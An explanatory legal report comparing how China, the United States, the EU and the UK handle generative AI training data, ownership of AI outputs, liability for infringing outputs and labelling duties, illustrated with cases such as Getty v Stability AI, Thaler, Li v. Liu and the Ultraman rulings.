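# National rules on AI outputs and training data, and their effect on international AI coordination

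## Where national law meets an AI system

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound, video or code in response to a request. Developers build them by copying very large numbers of existing works. People in most countries can use these systems over the internet, but the laws that govern them are national. China, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom differ on what a developer may copy to train a system, who owns what the system produces, and who is responsible for that output and must label it as artificial. Most of this law is copyright law, and the rest is rules on labelling and permitted content.

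### One model, from copied works to an output

Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI, is a convenient example because courts in both the United States and England have examined it. The law blog TechnoLlama describes Stability AI as a UK-registered company founded in 2019.

Its training data (the works and other material that developers copy and process to build a model) came from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion pictures paired with text. The lawyer Mattias Rättzén, in *Location Is All You Need* (2024), traces the collection to nearly 3 billion public web pages. LAION's developers downloaded the pictures and later discarded them, so anyone training on the collection has to download them again. Each download is a copy, and engineers make more copies when they convert the files, filter them and move them to faster storage. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright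 and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) that this stage clearly involves the author's right to control copying, even if the files are later deleted. The legal question is whether the developer may make these copies without permission.

Training then runs small batches of examples through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers it learns, to bring its outputs closer to the examples. The batches are copies too, though they may not last long enough to count legally. One US court treated software in a computer's working memory as a copy because a technician could read it there. Another did not count a television stream held in a buffer for no more than 1.2 seconds at a time.

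A harder question is whether the finished weights are themselves a copy of the works. Public Knowledge, a US advocacy group, told the Copyright Office that Stable Diffusion's weights take up 4 gigabytes, while the pictures in a smaller version of the LAION collection take up around 80,000 gigabytes. The weights are too small to hold all the pictures, but they may well hold a few. Researchers who typed the name "Ann Graham Lotz" into a diffusion model, the same type of model as Stable Diffusion, got back a near-identical copy of a portrait from the training data. The U.S. Copyright Office would decide model by model, according to how much protected expression the weights retain. The English High Court held in 2025 that Stable Diffusion's weights are not an infringing copy, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory.

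If a model's weights contain copies of protected works, everyone who downloads the weights is also copying those works, including people who had no part in the training. Providers, the companies that develop models or offer them to users, differ in how widely they distribute the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs on cloud servers and sell access. Apple puts small models on its devices. Meta, Microsoft and Google have published some weights for anyone to download. Users downloaded one version of Meta's Llama 3 more than six million times in a month, according to a figure the Copyright Office cites from Hugging Face, a website that hosts such models.

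When a user then makes a request, a basic image generator can answer from its weights alone, but many chatbots first fetch documents and base their answer on them, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). For example, when asked which show won the drama prize at the 2024 Emmys, Anthropic's assistant Claude can write a search query, send it to an outside search engine, retrieve the full text of articles from CBS and Billboard, and answer from them. This creates new copies, for a different purpose from the training copies and possibly in a different country, so the question of permission comes up again. News publishers are especially worried about this stage.

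The output raises several legal questions. One is whether it copies an existing work, since users have obtained near-exact film stills and passages of news stories. Others are whether anyone owns it if it copies nothing, whether somebody must mark it as machine-made, and whether the user or the provider is responsible if it breaks the law in some other way.

A legal answer at one stage doesn't settle the next. For example, a lawfully trained model can still produce an unlawful picture. In the Copyright Office's view, each use of a work needs separate consideration because the same copying may be fair for one purpose but not another.

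### The right to copy, and exceptions to it

Most of these questions go back to the right of reproduction in the *Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works* (1979). This is the current text of a treaty that ten countries first signed in 1886 and that the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) administers. Article 9(1) gives authors the exclusive right to authorise the reproduction of their works "in any manner or form", so nobody else may copy a work without the author's consent unless the law allows it.

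National statutes define copying broadly. In UK law it includes storing a work electronically, and the EU reproduction right covers temporary and permanent copies, whole or partial. A copy counts even if no person reads it. The EU's Court of Justice held that an extract of eleven words can be enough if those words express the author's own intellectual creation. However, copyright does not cover ideas or styles, so a developer who takes only those has not infringed.

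An exception permits copying that would otherwise infringe copyright. In the United States, the main exception for AI developers is fair use, which courts judge case by case. The EU has legislated a specific exception for text and data mining, the computer analysis of works. The right of reproduction looks much the same across countries, but the exceptions to it differ, and most of the international disagreement over training data is about them.

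### Which country's law applies

An author holds separate national copyrights rather than a single worldwide one. Rättzén describes these rights as arising automatically in each country from the moment of creation. Under the principle of territoriality, a country's copyright law governs only acts done in that country. For disputes, Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention provides that the extent of an author's protection is "governed exclusively by the laws of the country where protection is claimed".

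An author can't win simply by invoking whichever country's law suits her. The Aberdeen law lecturer Michiel Poesen explains why in *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI* (2025). Suppose an author relies on the law of country X, but the developer downloaded and stored her work on a server in country Y. The court applies X's law because she invoked it, but that law protects only against copying in X. No copying took place there, so her claim fails. She may have a claim under Y's law, unless Y permits the copying.

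Getty Images, the picture agency, sued Stability AI in London over the training of Stable Diffusion on its photographs. It withdrew that part of the case during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). The judge said that Getty might be able to sue "in the jurisdiction where the Model was in fact trained" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025).

Courts can usually tell where a copy was made, because the file is stored on a particular server. This is harder when an engineer in one country operates a server in another, and no treaty says which country's law applies. Canada's Supreme Court has listed the relevant links to a country as the locations of the content provider, the host server, the intermediaries and the end user. Under that approach, two countries can each have a good claim to regulate the same conduct. Judges applying the territoriality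 principle may therefore still take account of events abroad, provided they can locate an infringement in their own country.

Berne also has a rule of "national treatment", which requires a member country to give foreign authors the rights it gives its own. The WIPO copy of the 1886 text already has a version of this rule, but authors first had to complete any formalities required in the work's country of origin. The modern text abolishes formalities.

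If a company copies a French photographer's picture in Virginia, US law applies rather than French law. The photographer has the same right as an American photographer and runs the same risk that a court will call the copying fair use. National treatment stops a country from discriminating against foreigners, but the country can still protect everyone less generously than its neighbours do, down to the minimum the treaty sets.

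### The three-step test

That minimum includes a limit on exceptions. Berne had no general right of reproduction until 1967, when delegates at a conference in Stockholm added one. Their main difficulty was agreeing how far countries could restrict it. Lawyers call the formula they agreed on, in Article 9(2), the three-step test. A country may permit copying in "certain special cases", provided that the copying does not interfere with the work's "normal exploitation", roughly the usual ways of earning money from it, and does not unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. TRIPS, the intellectual property agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO), later applied the same test to an author's other exclusive rights.

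The Stockholm delegates used photocopying as an example to explain what they meant. Making a very large number of copies may conflict with normal exploitation, in which case no exception can permit it. Making a rather large number for use in industrial firms may be acceptable if the firms pay fair compensation. A few copies for individual or scientific use may be free. Payment can therefore make an exception acceptable if it would otherwise fail the third step, but not if it fails the second.

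The only formal ruling on the TRIPS version came in 2000, when a WTO panel examined a US exemption that let many bars, restaurants and shops play music without paying royalties. Researchers for the US Congress had estimated that about 65 per cent of eating places and 72 per cent of drinking places fell under an earlier and slightly stricter size limit, and the European side argued that this turned the exception into the rule. The panel found against the United States, which agreed to amend its law rather than appeal, according to Christakos in *WTO Panel Report on Section 110(5) of the U.S. Copyright Act*. The United States was still reporting on its progress in 2021, in a one-page status report numbered as the 192nd addendum (WTO, *United States*, 2021).

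The test leaves room for different national rules partly because enforcement is slow and partly because of its wording. Article 9(2) allows countries to create exceptions but does not require them to, so a country with a broad exception and a country with none may both comply. The panel read "certain special cases" to require a clear definition and a narrow scope, and declined to judge whether the policy behind an exception was legitimate. In 1996, the states negotiating a further copyright treaty agreed that members could "devise new exceptions and limitations that are appropriate in the digital network environment".

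Specialists disagree about what the test means for AI training, and much of the disagreement is about the second step. Martin Senftleben, in Wolters Kluwer's *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training* (2025), argues that an output which imitates only a style takes nothing that copyright protects, so it cannot conflict with the normal exploitation of any particular work. On this view, the harm to authors falls under the third step, where lawmakers can remedy it by making AI companies pay. Wolters Kluwer's *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view of some commercial training. It argues that if users accept AI output as a substitute for human work, on a scale that depresses demand for that work, the exception fails at the second step and a levy cannot fix this. Training for genuinely non-commercial research would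 fare better. *Text and Data Mining, Generative AI, and the Copyright Three-Step Test* takes a third position, that copies for data mining arguably fall outside the international right of reproduction altogether, so the test applies only where a country's own law says so.

EU law does say so, so European rightsholders can argue against the data-mining exception in an ordinary court. Elsewhere the test looks like a weak constraint for now. The only ruling on it is about 25 years old and did not involve computers, and a government that adopted any of these three readings could probably defend its choice for years.

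### Regulatory arbitrage

When national rules differ and each applies only within its own country's borders, a business may be able to engage in regulatory arbitrage, which means placing an activity in a country with looser rules while still serving customers in stricter ones. The EU's Court of Justice considered this possibility in *L'Oréal v eBay*, a case about online sales of trademarked goods from outside the EU to consumers inside it. The court reasoned that if trademark law did not cover such offers, an online business could move its servers abroad and go on selling to the same customers, and it held that the law applied.

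AI training seems well suited to the same manoeuvre. In Poesen's example, a developer in a strict country trains its model in a lenient one, then brings the model home and sells it there. Rättzén calls this a loophole in the international copyright system and thinks developers may use it, though in 2024 he had not yet seen any relocate for that reason.

The remaining questions are whether differences between national rules move AI activity from one country to another, and whether they affect safety governance, meaning the laws, standards and agreements meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems through measures such as testing, incident reporting and human oversight. Either effect could occur without the other. Companies could move their training abroad to avoid copyright claims while governments continued to agree on safety tests. Governments could also seriously disagree over copied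 books even if no data centres moved to another country.

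## Who owns what an AI produces

A company that designs its packaging with an image generator will probably want to stop rivals from using the same picture. It can do this only if somebody owns the copyright, which depends on the country where the rival makes its copies. Despite the differences in their statutes, China, the United States, the EU and the UK all let a person who edits AI output creatively own the copyright in that contribution. They disagree about whether writing prompts (the instructions a user types into the system) also counts as a creative contribution, and about whether anyone can own the copyright in a picture if no person contributed anything creative.

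### The United States

US copyright law requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this rule with *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture made by his AI system, the Creativity Machine. He applied to register the copyright and named the system as the only author. The Copyright Office refused. A federal district court upheld the refusal in August 2023, and the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia did the same in March 2025.

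The US Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so the appeals judges inferred its meaning from the rest of the statute. *Who Owns What Technology Creates?* (Boderone and Stein, 2026) goes through the provisions the judges relied on. Under the Act, authors own property, which a machine can't do. The Act ties the length of copyright to the author's life and has rules on inheritance, which make no sense for a machine. Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions, and the judges reasoned that machines don't form intentions. Wherever the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools.

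Thaler objected that companies don't have lifespans or heirs either, yet an employer counts as the author of what its staff create under US law. The judges answered that the Act only treats the employer as the author, and that a human must still have made the work.

The Supreme Court refused to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026. Schneider (2026), in *The Final Word?*, says this ends Thaler's case, "at least for now". The refusal leaves the appeals court's decision in place, but the Supreme Court did not rule on whether that decision was right.

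Thaler's case was also easy, because he had told the Copyright Office that no person contributed to the picture. He later argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but he raised this too late for the judges to consider. *Copyrighting AI and Art* (IP & Media Law Updates, 2026) points out that the judges expressly left open how much a person using AI as a tool must do to count as the author.

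*Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025), the fullest official answer to date, concludes that prompts alone don't give the user copyright in the output, at least with the technology generally available in 2025. In the Office's view, a prompt conveys only an idea, which copyright doesn't cover, and the system supplies the expression. The Office took the unpredictability of the results as evidence that the user doesn't control that expression. Its earlier guidance compared the user to a client who describes a painting to an artist but doesn't paint it. A prompt may be creative enough to be copyrighted as writing, but this gives the user no rights in the picture.

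Users can still own what they add. The New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* lists the contributions that the U.S. Copyright Office accepts: a person's own work if it remains perceptible in the output, a creative selection or arrangement of AI material, and creative changes to that material. The Office has registered hundreds of works on this basis, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The artist behind one of them, *Rose Enigma*, gave Stable Diffusion a hand-drawn image and a prompt. The registration excludes everything in the final image that didn't come from a human, according to IPWatchdog's *The U.S. Copyright Office, GenAI, and the Advancement of Culture* (2025).

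Two artists are challenging the US Copyright Office's approach in court. Jason Allen won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which he made by giving more than 600 prompts to the image generator Midjourney and refining the result in Photoshop. The Office asked him to exclude the parts that Midjourney had generated. He refused, so it denied registration, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*.

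Allen's best argument compares his work to photography. Photographers own their pictures even when chance plays a large part in them, and he says the Office has never asked them for the precise control it asks of AI users. The government replies that his prompts were only ideas and that Midjourney made the expressive choices. The comparison is fair about unpredictability, but a photographer chooses the framing and the moment, and anyone can see those choices in the photograph. Allen would have to show that the choices in his prompts are similarly visible in the image, and rejecting hundreds of versions looks more like choosing a picture than making one.

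Ankit Sahni, who sued in May 2026, may have better facts than Allen. He photographed a sunset over a building and had AI software redo the photograph in the style of van Gogh's *Starry Night*. His photograph is still recognisable in the result, so it is hard to say which parts he should give up. He argues that the Office applied a blanket rule instead of examining his case. If either artist wins, the court may only tell the Office to reconsider the application, without ruling that people own what they prompt. The judge in Allen's case had not ruled by 31 August 2026, according to Boderone and Stein.

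### China

The Beijing Internet Court took a different view of prompts in *Li v. Liu*, in November 2023. According to the court's summary in The National Law Review, Li made a picture with Stable Diffusion that February and shared it online. Liu then posted it without permission.

Chinese law protects a creation if it belongs to literature, art or science, is original, has a definite form, and is an intellectual achievement. The parties disputed only originality and intellectual achievement. On intellectual achievement, the judges considered everything Li had done from first conceiving the picture to choosing the final image. According to Mondaq's *AI Generated Content*, they reasoned that he had designed the character's appearance, selected and ordered the prompts, set the system's parameters, and picked the image that matched what he wanted. On originality, they noted that he had kept adjusting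 the prompts and parameters after seeing a first version, and they found that the result reflected his aesthetic judgement.

The court therefore treated Li as the author and the developer of Stable Diffusion as only the supplier of the tool. Li still had to state clearly which AI model he had used, out of good faith and respect for the public's right to know, according to CMS's *China*. Liu had to post an apology for at least 24 hours and pay 500 yuan, about $70, plus small court fees, according to ciplawyer.cn (2023).

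The Beijing judges and the US Copyright Office applied different tests to much the same activity. The judges asked whether the user had invested thought and taste in getting the picture, while the Office asks whether the user determined its details. Someone who spends an afternoon refining prompts can easily pass the Beijing test and fail the American one.

Later Chinese decisions have made the Beijing test harder to satisfy. In March 2025 the People's Court in Zhangjiagang, Jiangsu province, refused to protect three AI-generated pictures of butterfly chairs, and an appeal failed. The court accepted that people can own what they create with AI as a tool, but found too little human input in these pictures, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Chinese court finds that AI generated images are not protected by copyright* (2025). It based this finding partly on evidence that the claimant couldn't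 reproduce the pictures with nearly identical prompts, which is similar to the US Copyright Office's argument about unpredictability.

Linklaters' *China* describes a case in which another court put the burden of proof on the person claiming copyright. He had to explain his creative thinking, his prompts, and how he selected and modified the results, and support all of this with evidence. His evidence was insufficient. Claimants with better records or more editing can still win. The UK Government cites a Chinese case in which two businesses had to pay a claimant for using, without permission, an image he had generated and then altered with editing software.

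A district court in Shanghai held that the prompts in one dispute were not copyrightable works because they were unordered lists of common artistic terms, according to China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026). A Chinese user may therefore own a picture without owning the prompts behind it, while a user in the United States may own the prompts but not the picture.

DLA Piper's *AI and copyright* (2026) describes the US position on AI-generated content as less permissive than many others, most notably China's. This is clearly true if *Li v. Liu* represents Chinese law, but the gap is narrower if the Zhangjiagang decision does. These decisions don't bind other Chinese courts, so users in China can't yet be sure which approach a judge will take.

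### The European Union

EU law protects a work if it is the "author's own intellectual creation", which means it must express the author's free and creative choices. The EU's Court of Justice applied this test to photography in a 2011 case about a portrait of a schoolgirl. The photographer can choose the background, pose and lighting beforehand, then the framing and angle, and later how to develop the picture. Through these choices she gives the portrait her "personal touch".

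The Court of Justice has not decided whether prompts can do the same. The UK Government thinks EU copyright is unlikely to cover wholly AI-generated output, because the standard relies on human qualities such as creativity and personality. It expects much the same results for AI-assisted work as in the UK.

The Municipal Court in Prague gave an early national ruling in October 2023. A man had used the image generator DALL-E to make a picture of two parties signing a contract for his website. A law firm copied the picture onto its own site, and he sued. He lost because Czech law requires a natural person as author, and the court found that this picture was not the result of a person's creative activity. It also noted that his only evidence that the picture came from his prompt was his own word. In the court's view, the prompt supplied at most the idea for the picture.

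The Prague court's ruling doesn't support any broad conclusion, although lawyers often cite it. A single national court decided the case on very little evidence, and the claimant relied on one short prompt. A claimant with a long record of revisions would present a harder case, and French and German courts wouldn't have to follow the ruling.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 has a special rule for computer-generated works, which it defines as works made "in circumstances such that there is no human author". Section 9(3) treats whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for creating the work as its author, and the copyright lasts 50 years. The minister responsible, Lord Young, told Parliament that this was the first copyright law in the world that tried to deal specifically with artificial intelligence. He wanted to give people the confidence to invest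 in AI. The rule was also meant to cover works such as weather maps and statistical data.

It is not obvious who makes the necessary arrangements when someone uses an image generator. The UK Government thinks it will usually be the person who enters the prompt. The main English case on the section, from 2006, was about the pictures a video game displays during play. The judge favoured the programmer over the player, who had contributed no artistic skill. A user who types detailed prompts contributes more than that player did, but a provider could still cite the case to claim the output. Providers may not want to, however. OpenAI told the government that it does "not claim copyright over generated outputs".

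Section 9(3), which dates from 1988, may contradict itself. It applies only to original works, and British courts have since adopted the EU standard, under which an original work is its author's own intellectual creation. A work with no human author can hardly meet that standard. The UK Government doubts that a court would rule that the section never applies, because Parliament plainly meant it to have some effect, but no case explains what an original work without a human author would look like. Hong Kong, India, New Zealand and Singapore have similar rules, which courts have also barely tested.

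The government now proposes to remove the protection unless evidence of its value emerges. Its 2024 consultation found very little evidence that anyone uses it, and 78 per cent of those who answered the relevant questions in the online survey opposed keeping it. That figure partly reflects how many creative workers responded, but AI companies showed little interest in defending the rule. The government also argues that people no longer need the promise of copyright to make computer-generated works, which were expensive to produce in the 1980s but now cost almost nothing. Section 9(3) remains law until Parliament amends the 1988 Act.

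Removing it would have less effect on music and video. UK law gives producers separate rights in their sound recordings and films, whether or not making them involved any creativity. A recording of birdsong qualifies, and so would a recording of an AI-generated song. A rival could then be free to perform the tune but not to copy the audio file. The EU has comparable rights.

### The same picture in four places

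Suppose a designer at a tea company wants a picture of a lighthouse. She gives an image generator twenty prompts, revising the wording each time, and chooses the last result. She then repaints the sky by hand and adds a fishing boat she drew herself. A rival prints the finished picture on its own boxes in all four jurisdictions.

In the United States, the company has a good claim to copyright in the sky and the boat, if they are creative enough, but none in the lighthouse. The designer's twenty prompts don't change that under the Copyright Office's approach, and the government takes the same view of Allen's 600 prompts. When the company registers the picture, it must disclose the AI material and describe what the designer added. The rival copied the whole picture, so the company can sue over the parts it owns. But a more careful rival could crop out the boat, paint a new sky and keep the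 lighthouse.

China offers the company its best chance of owning the lighthouse as well. The designer would need to have saved her prompts, settings and intermediate versions, and to be able to explain why she made each change. If she kept only the finished file, the company could lose its claim to the lighthouse and perhaps have to rely on her edits. Winning might not be worth much, judging by the 500 yuan that Li received.

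An EU court would probably protect the sky and the boat too, but the lighthouse is a harder case. The company could compare its twenty rounds of revision to a photographer adjusting pose and lighting. The rival would answer that a photographer's choices appear in the photograph, whereas the system determined the shape of the lighthouse and the colour of the sea. The rival's argument seems stronger under current law, but national courts could reasonably disagree until the Court of Justice rules.

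In the UK, the company can argue either that the designer's choices make her the author, or that the lighthouse picture has no human author and section 9(3) gives the copyright to whoever arranged for its creation. The rival's best reply to the second argument would be that a picture without a human author can't be original. If Parliament repeals the section, the company will be in roughly the same position as in the EU.

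Owning the picture wouldn't protect the company if the lighthouse turned out to copy someone else's, which is a separate question of liability.

### Whether a company should move

The tea company has no reason to move to China to protect its lighthouse picture, because the law of the country where it seeks protection applies, whether or not the picture is protected at home. A company can therefore rely on the reasoning in *Li v. Liu* against someone who copies its picture in Beijing, but not against someone who copies it in California, whether the company itself is based in California or Beijing.

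Mementum Lab, a French company, claims rights in Tung Tung Tung Sahur, a cartoon wooden stick with a face and a baseball bat. The character became famous through AI-generated videos and appears in a popular game on the Roblox platform. A company behind the game sued instead of paying for a licence. It argues that the rights "do not exist" because US copyright requires a human author, according to WNYC's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art*. Some US courts look to a work's home country to decide who first owned it, but US law generally determines whether the work qualifies for US copyright at all, so Mementum's being French does not affect that question.

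Ownership rules could still indirectly affect where AI companies invest. Customers might pay more for an image generator if they can own the pictures, so providers might do better in countries that allow this. The UK Government found little support for the idea. The United States and China both attract more AI investment than the UK without a rule like section 9(3), though this is weak evidence because the countries differ in so many other ways. OpenAI's statement that repeal wouldn't affect it is more direct evidence. However, 41 per cent of respondents who answered a question about how repeal would affect their own organisation expected some harm, and their most common worry was that it would cause confusion. Only about a third of all respondents answered that question.

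Even if customers care about their rights to the pictures, those rights depend on where they use them. A Chinese customer has the same rights in China whether the provider's servers are in Shanghai or Virginia, so the provider has a reason to sell in China but not to move there.

To deal with differences between national copyright rules, Boderone and Stein advise companies to add real human creativity to AI output and keep records of prompts, revisions and edits. The same records can support both a copyright registration in the US and a lawsuit in China. Where copyright is doubtful, companies can use contracts and trade secrets instead. AI providers already rely on contract terms to stop rivals from training models on their outputs.

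### Patents

Patent offices and courts have come closer to agreement. Thaler also filed patent applications worldwide naming another of his AI systems, DABUS, as the inventor. An appeal board of the European Patent Office rejected his applications in 2021, as did a US appeals court in 2022 and the UK Supreme Court in 2023. China's patent examination rules also require the inventor to be an individual. South Africa granted Thaler a patent in 2021, but its patent office doesn't examine applications in substance. The courts and offices that rejected his applications each found, under their own patent law and without a treaty on AI, that an inventor has to be a person.

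The agreement covers only the easy case, where the applicant says that no human invented anything. Copyright law is nearly as uniform on that point, apart from section 9(3) and the rules modelled on it. When a scientist uses AI to help with an invention, someone may have to decide whether she contributed enough to count as the inventor, and national laws could diverge on that question as they have over prompts. The question seldom arises so far, because applicants can name a person as the inventor. Under its own rules, the European Patent Office does not check whether that person is the right one.

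## Who answers for outputs, and how they must be marked

If the tea company's picture of a lighthouse copied someone else's painting, the painter could sue the company that printed the picture, the provider whose system produced it, or both. Even if the picture copies nothing, someone may have to label it as artificial, and some pictures are illegal even when they are original. The rules on copying, labeling and illegal content mostly apply to whoever offers or uses the system, regardless of where its developer trained it.

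### When an output copies a protected work

Chinese courts were among the first to decide such cases. The best-known cases involve Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The character's Chinese licensee sued two AI businesses and won both times, but for different reasons.

The Guangzhou Internet Court ruled in February 2024 against the operator of Tab, a website that sold subscriptions to a chatbot and an image generator. Users who asked for Ultraman received recognisable pictures of him, some merged with characters such as Sailor Moon. The pictures came from another company's service, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Awaken the Warrior of Light* (2024) points out. The court still held that Tab's operator had itself reproduced and adapted the character, according to *Copyright Implications and Legal Responses to AI Training* (2025).

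*China GenAI Litigation Update* (Ran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the court may have applied strict liability, because it found infringement without asking whether the operator knew about the pictures or could have prevented them. The court considered fault only when it set the damages. The operator had no complaints procedure, didn't warn users about the risk of infringement and didn't clearly mark its product, according to Mondaq's *An AI Company Generated Ultraman Pictures Were Found Liable of Copyright Infringement*. In its favour, it had started blocking such pictures after the licensee sued, with some success.

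The licensee asked for 300,000 yuan and received 10,000, about $1,400. The court also ordered the operator to filter keywords to stop users from generating more infringing pictures. It refused to order Ultraman's removal from the training data because the operator hadn't trained the model.

In September 2024, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on a platform that ran Stable Diffusion and let users train LoRA models, small add-ons that adapt an image model to a particular character or style. Users uploaded pictures of Ultraman, trained add-ons on them and shared the results, so other users could generate images of him too. The court found that the platform had not infringed directly, since its users supplied the pictures and decided what to generate. But it held the platform liable for contributing to their infringement, because it should have known about the infringement and did too little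 to stop it.

The law firm Hogan Lovells sets out the court's reasons. The platform earned membership fees and promoted Ultraman add-ons on its homepage. The add-ons reproduced the character reliably, whereas ordinary prompts give unpredictable results, so the platform could have foreseen the infringement. The platform said in its terms that it would not review users' uploads. It began blocking infringing content only after the licensee sued, which suggested to the court that it could have done so earlier.

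For these reasons the platform could not use the "safe harbour", a rule that protects online services if they act promptly once notified of an infringement. It had to pay 30,000 yuan, about $4,200, and delete the infringing pictures and add-ons, but it could keep the rest of its users' uploads. An appeal court upheld the decision that December.

Platforms may need only fairly ordinary precautions to avoid liability. In November 2025 a district court in Shanghai considered an add-on that reproduced Medusa, a character from a Chinese animated series. It held the user who had trained and published the add-on directly liable, and cleared the platform. The platform had a complaints procedure and a user agreement with clauses on intellectual property, according to Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*.

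Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, see a consensus in these three cases that platforms don't infringe directly when users supply the data and the prompts. That describes Hangzhou and Shanghai, but in the Guangzhou case Tab's users supplied only a prompt. *Copyright Implications and Legal Responses to AI Training* describes a shift from strict liability towards leniency. The different facts explain the results at least as well. In Hangzhou, for example, the licensee had not claimed reproduction or adaptation. A provider whose model can draw Ultraman from a prompt alone still has reason to worry about the Guangzhou decision.

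It has had somewhat less reason since September 2026, when the Supreme People's Court (2026) published its *Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law*. Under the Opinions, liability for harm involving AI depends on fault unless a statute provides otherwise. In copyright cases, judges should match each party's liability to its control over the output. They should also consider who supplied the training data, what precautions each party took and how much each earned, as a senior judge explained in Meng (2026), *Supreme People's Court Issues Important Opinions*.

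The claimant must first show that the system produced the output and that the output is substantially similar to the protected work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data and how the model works. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the Opinions are judicial policy and don't create new law, but have considerable authority in practice.

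American law also separates making a copy from helping someone else make one. Direct infringement requires no knowledge or intent, but many courts ask whose act produced the copy. In the 2008 case about the 1.2-second television buffer, the appeals judges also held that customers who pressed "record" on a remote video recorder made the recordings themselves, even though the cable company owned the machines. AI providers can argue that users who type prompts are in the same position. But the cable customers chose a particular programme to copy, whereas someone who types "Ultraman" doesn't choose a specific picture. In their June 2025 lawsuit against the image generator Midjourney, Disney and Universal compared it to a vending machine.

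In March 2026, the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold companies liable for helping users infringe copyright. It ruled in *Cox v. Sony*, a case about an internet provider whose subscribers pirated music, that a service provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended people to use its service for that purpose. A claimant can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. Knowing about infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. The Hangzhou platform might lose even under this test, because it promoted the Ultraman add-ons, but a platform that merely neglected to filter would have a good defence. A claimant could still argue, as a separate ground of liability, that the provider profited directly from infringement it had the power to control.

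American claimants who do win can recover much more. US courts can award $750 to $30,000 for each registered work without proof of actual loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The Chinese awards are too small to deter a large provider, although complying with the orders to filter outputs may cost it more than the damages.

In the UK, a copyright owner does not have to prove knowledge to hold someone liable for copying a work or for "authorising" another person to copy it. The House of Lords interpreted "authorising" narrowly in a 1988 case about Amstrad's double cassette recorders. It held that Amstrad had not authorised copying, because the company made it easy for buyers to copy tapes but did not purport to give them permission. An AI provider could make the same argument about copies that users prompt its model to produce, unless the court decides that the provider itself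 made them. The provider could also share liability with a user if the two acted together and it knew the essential facts.

Getty's lawsuit against Stability AI might have clarified this, but Getty dropped its claim about outputs during the trial, as DLA Piper's *Can AI-generated content infringe pre-existing copyright works?* (2026) notes. German courts, however, have held providers liable for outputs that users prompted, including song lyrics in *GEMA v OpenAI*. *Like Company v Google* brought the question of chatbot output before the EU's Court of Justice.

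### Labels people can see, and labels they can't

China has the most extensive labelling duties of the four. Its labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and require two kinds of label. A visible or audible label shows that AI generated the content, for example through words on a picture or a spoken notice in a recording. A hidden label in the file's metadata (descriptive data stored with the file) identifies the content as AI-generated and includes the provider's name.

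The provider adds both the visible and hidden labels when it generates the content. Users must declare their use of AI when they publish the result. Social media platforms and other distributors must check files for hidden labels and put a warning on anything they confirm or suspect to be AI-generated, according to China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026). A provider can omit the visible label at a user's request if it explains that the user must label the content and keeps a record for at least six months.

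A Beijing court applied these duties to a user in March 2026. The user had published AI-generated videos that falsely claimed a dead livestreaming host had relied on pills and alcohol to work. The host's agency sued for damage to its reputation. The court ordered an apology and compensation, noting that the user had neither labelled the videos nor cited any sources. Labelling the videos would probably not have been enough to avoid liability, because the judge also expected users to check that what they publish is true.

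The EU divides the work differently, between providers and deployers. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. The method must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems as far as technically feasible. Article 50(4) requires deployers, the people or organisations that use an AI system professionally, to tell the public when they publish a deepfake. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

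Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act that entered into force in July 2026, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking duty in Article 50(2). It also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Breaking the transparency rules carries a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

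In the United States, labelling duties come mainly from the states. California's AI Transparency Act covers providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users and are publicly accessible in the state. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and offer a free tool for checking whether their system made a file. California moved the start date from January to August 2026, and separate duties for large online platforms begin in 2027. A narrower New York law requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers.

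The UK has no general duty to label AI output. Existing law on fraud, misleading advertising and data protection can apply to an unlabelled fake, but only if it also misleads consumers or does some other recognised harm.

| | Hidden mark | Visible label | Does it cover text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Required from the provider, in metadata | Normally required from the provider; users must also declare AI content | Yes |
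| EU | Required from the provider, in machine-readable form | Required from deployers for deepfakes and some public-interest text | Yes |
| California | Required from large providers | Providers must offer it as an option | No |
| UK | No general duty | No general duty | No general duty |

A single hidden record could meet many of the marking requirements in three of these places. California requires the provider's name, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. China requires an AI notice, the provider's name or code, and a content number. A provider could store all of this in one image file, with the Chinese information in the format that China's mandatory standard prescribes.

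The record may not satisfy the EU's robustness requirement, however, because metadata can disappear when someone takes a screenshot or uploads the file to a website. A watermark, a faint pattern in the picture itself that software can detect, would help. Text is harder to mark because it usually has no file attached once someone copies and pastes it. A provider must still mark text if it serves China or the EU, but not if it serves only California.

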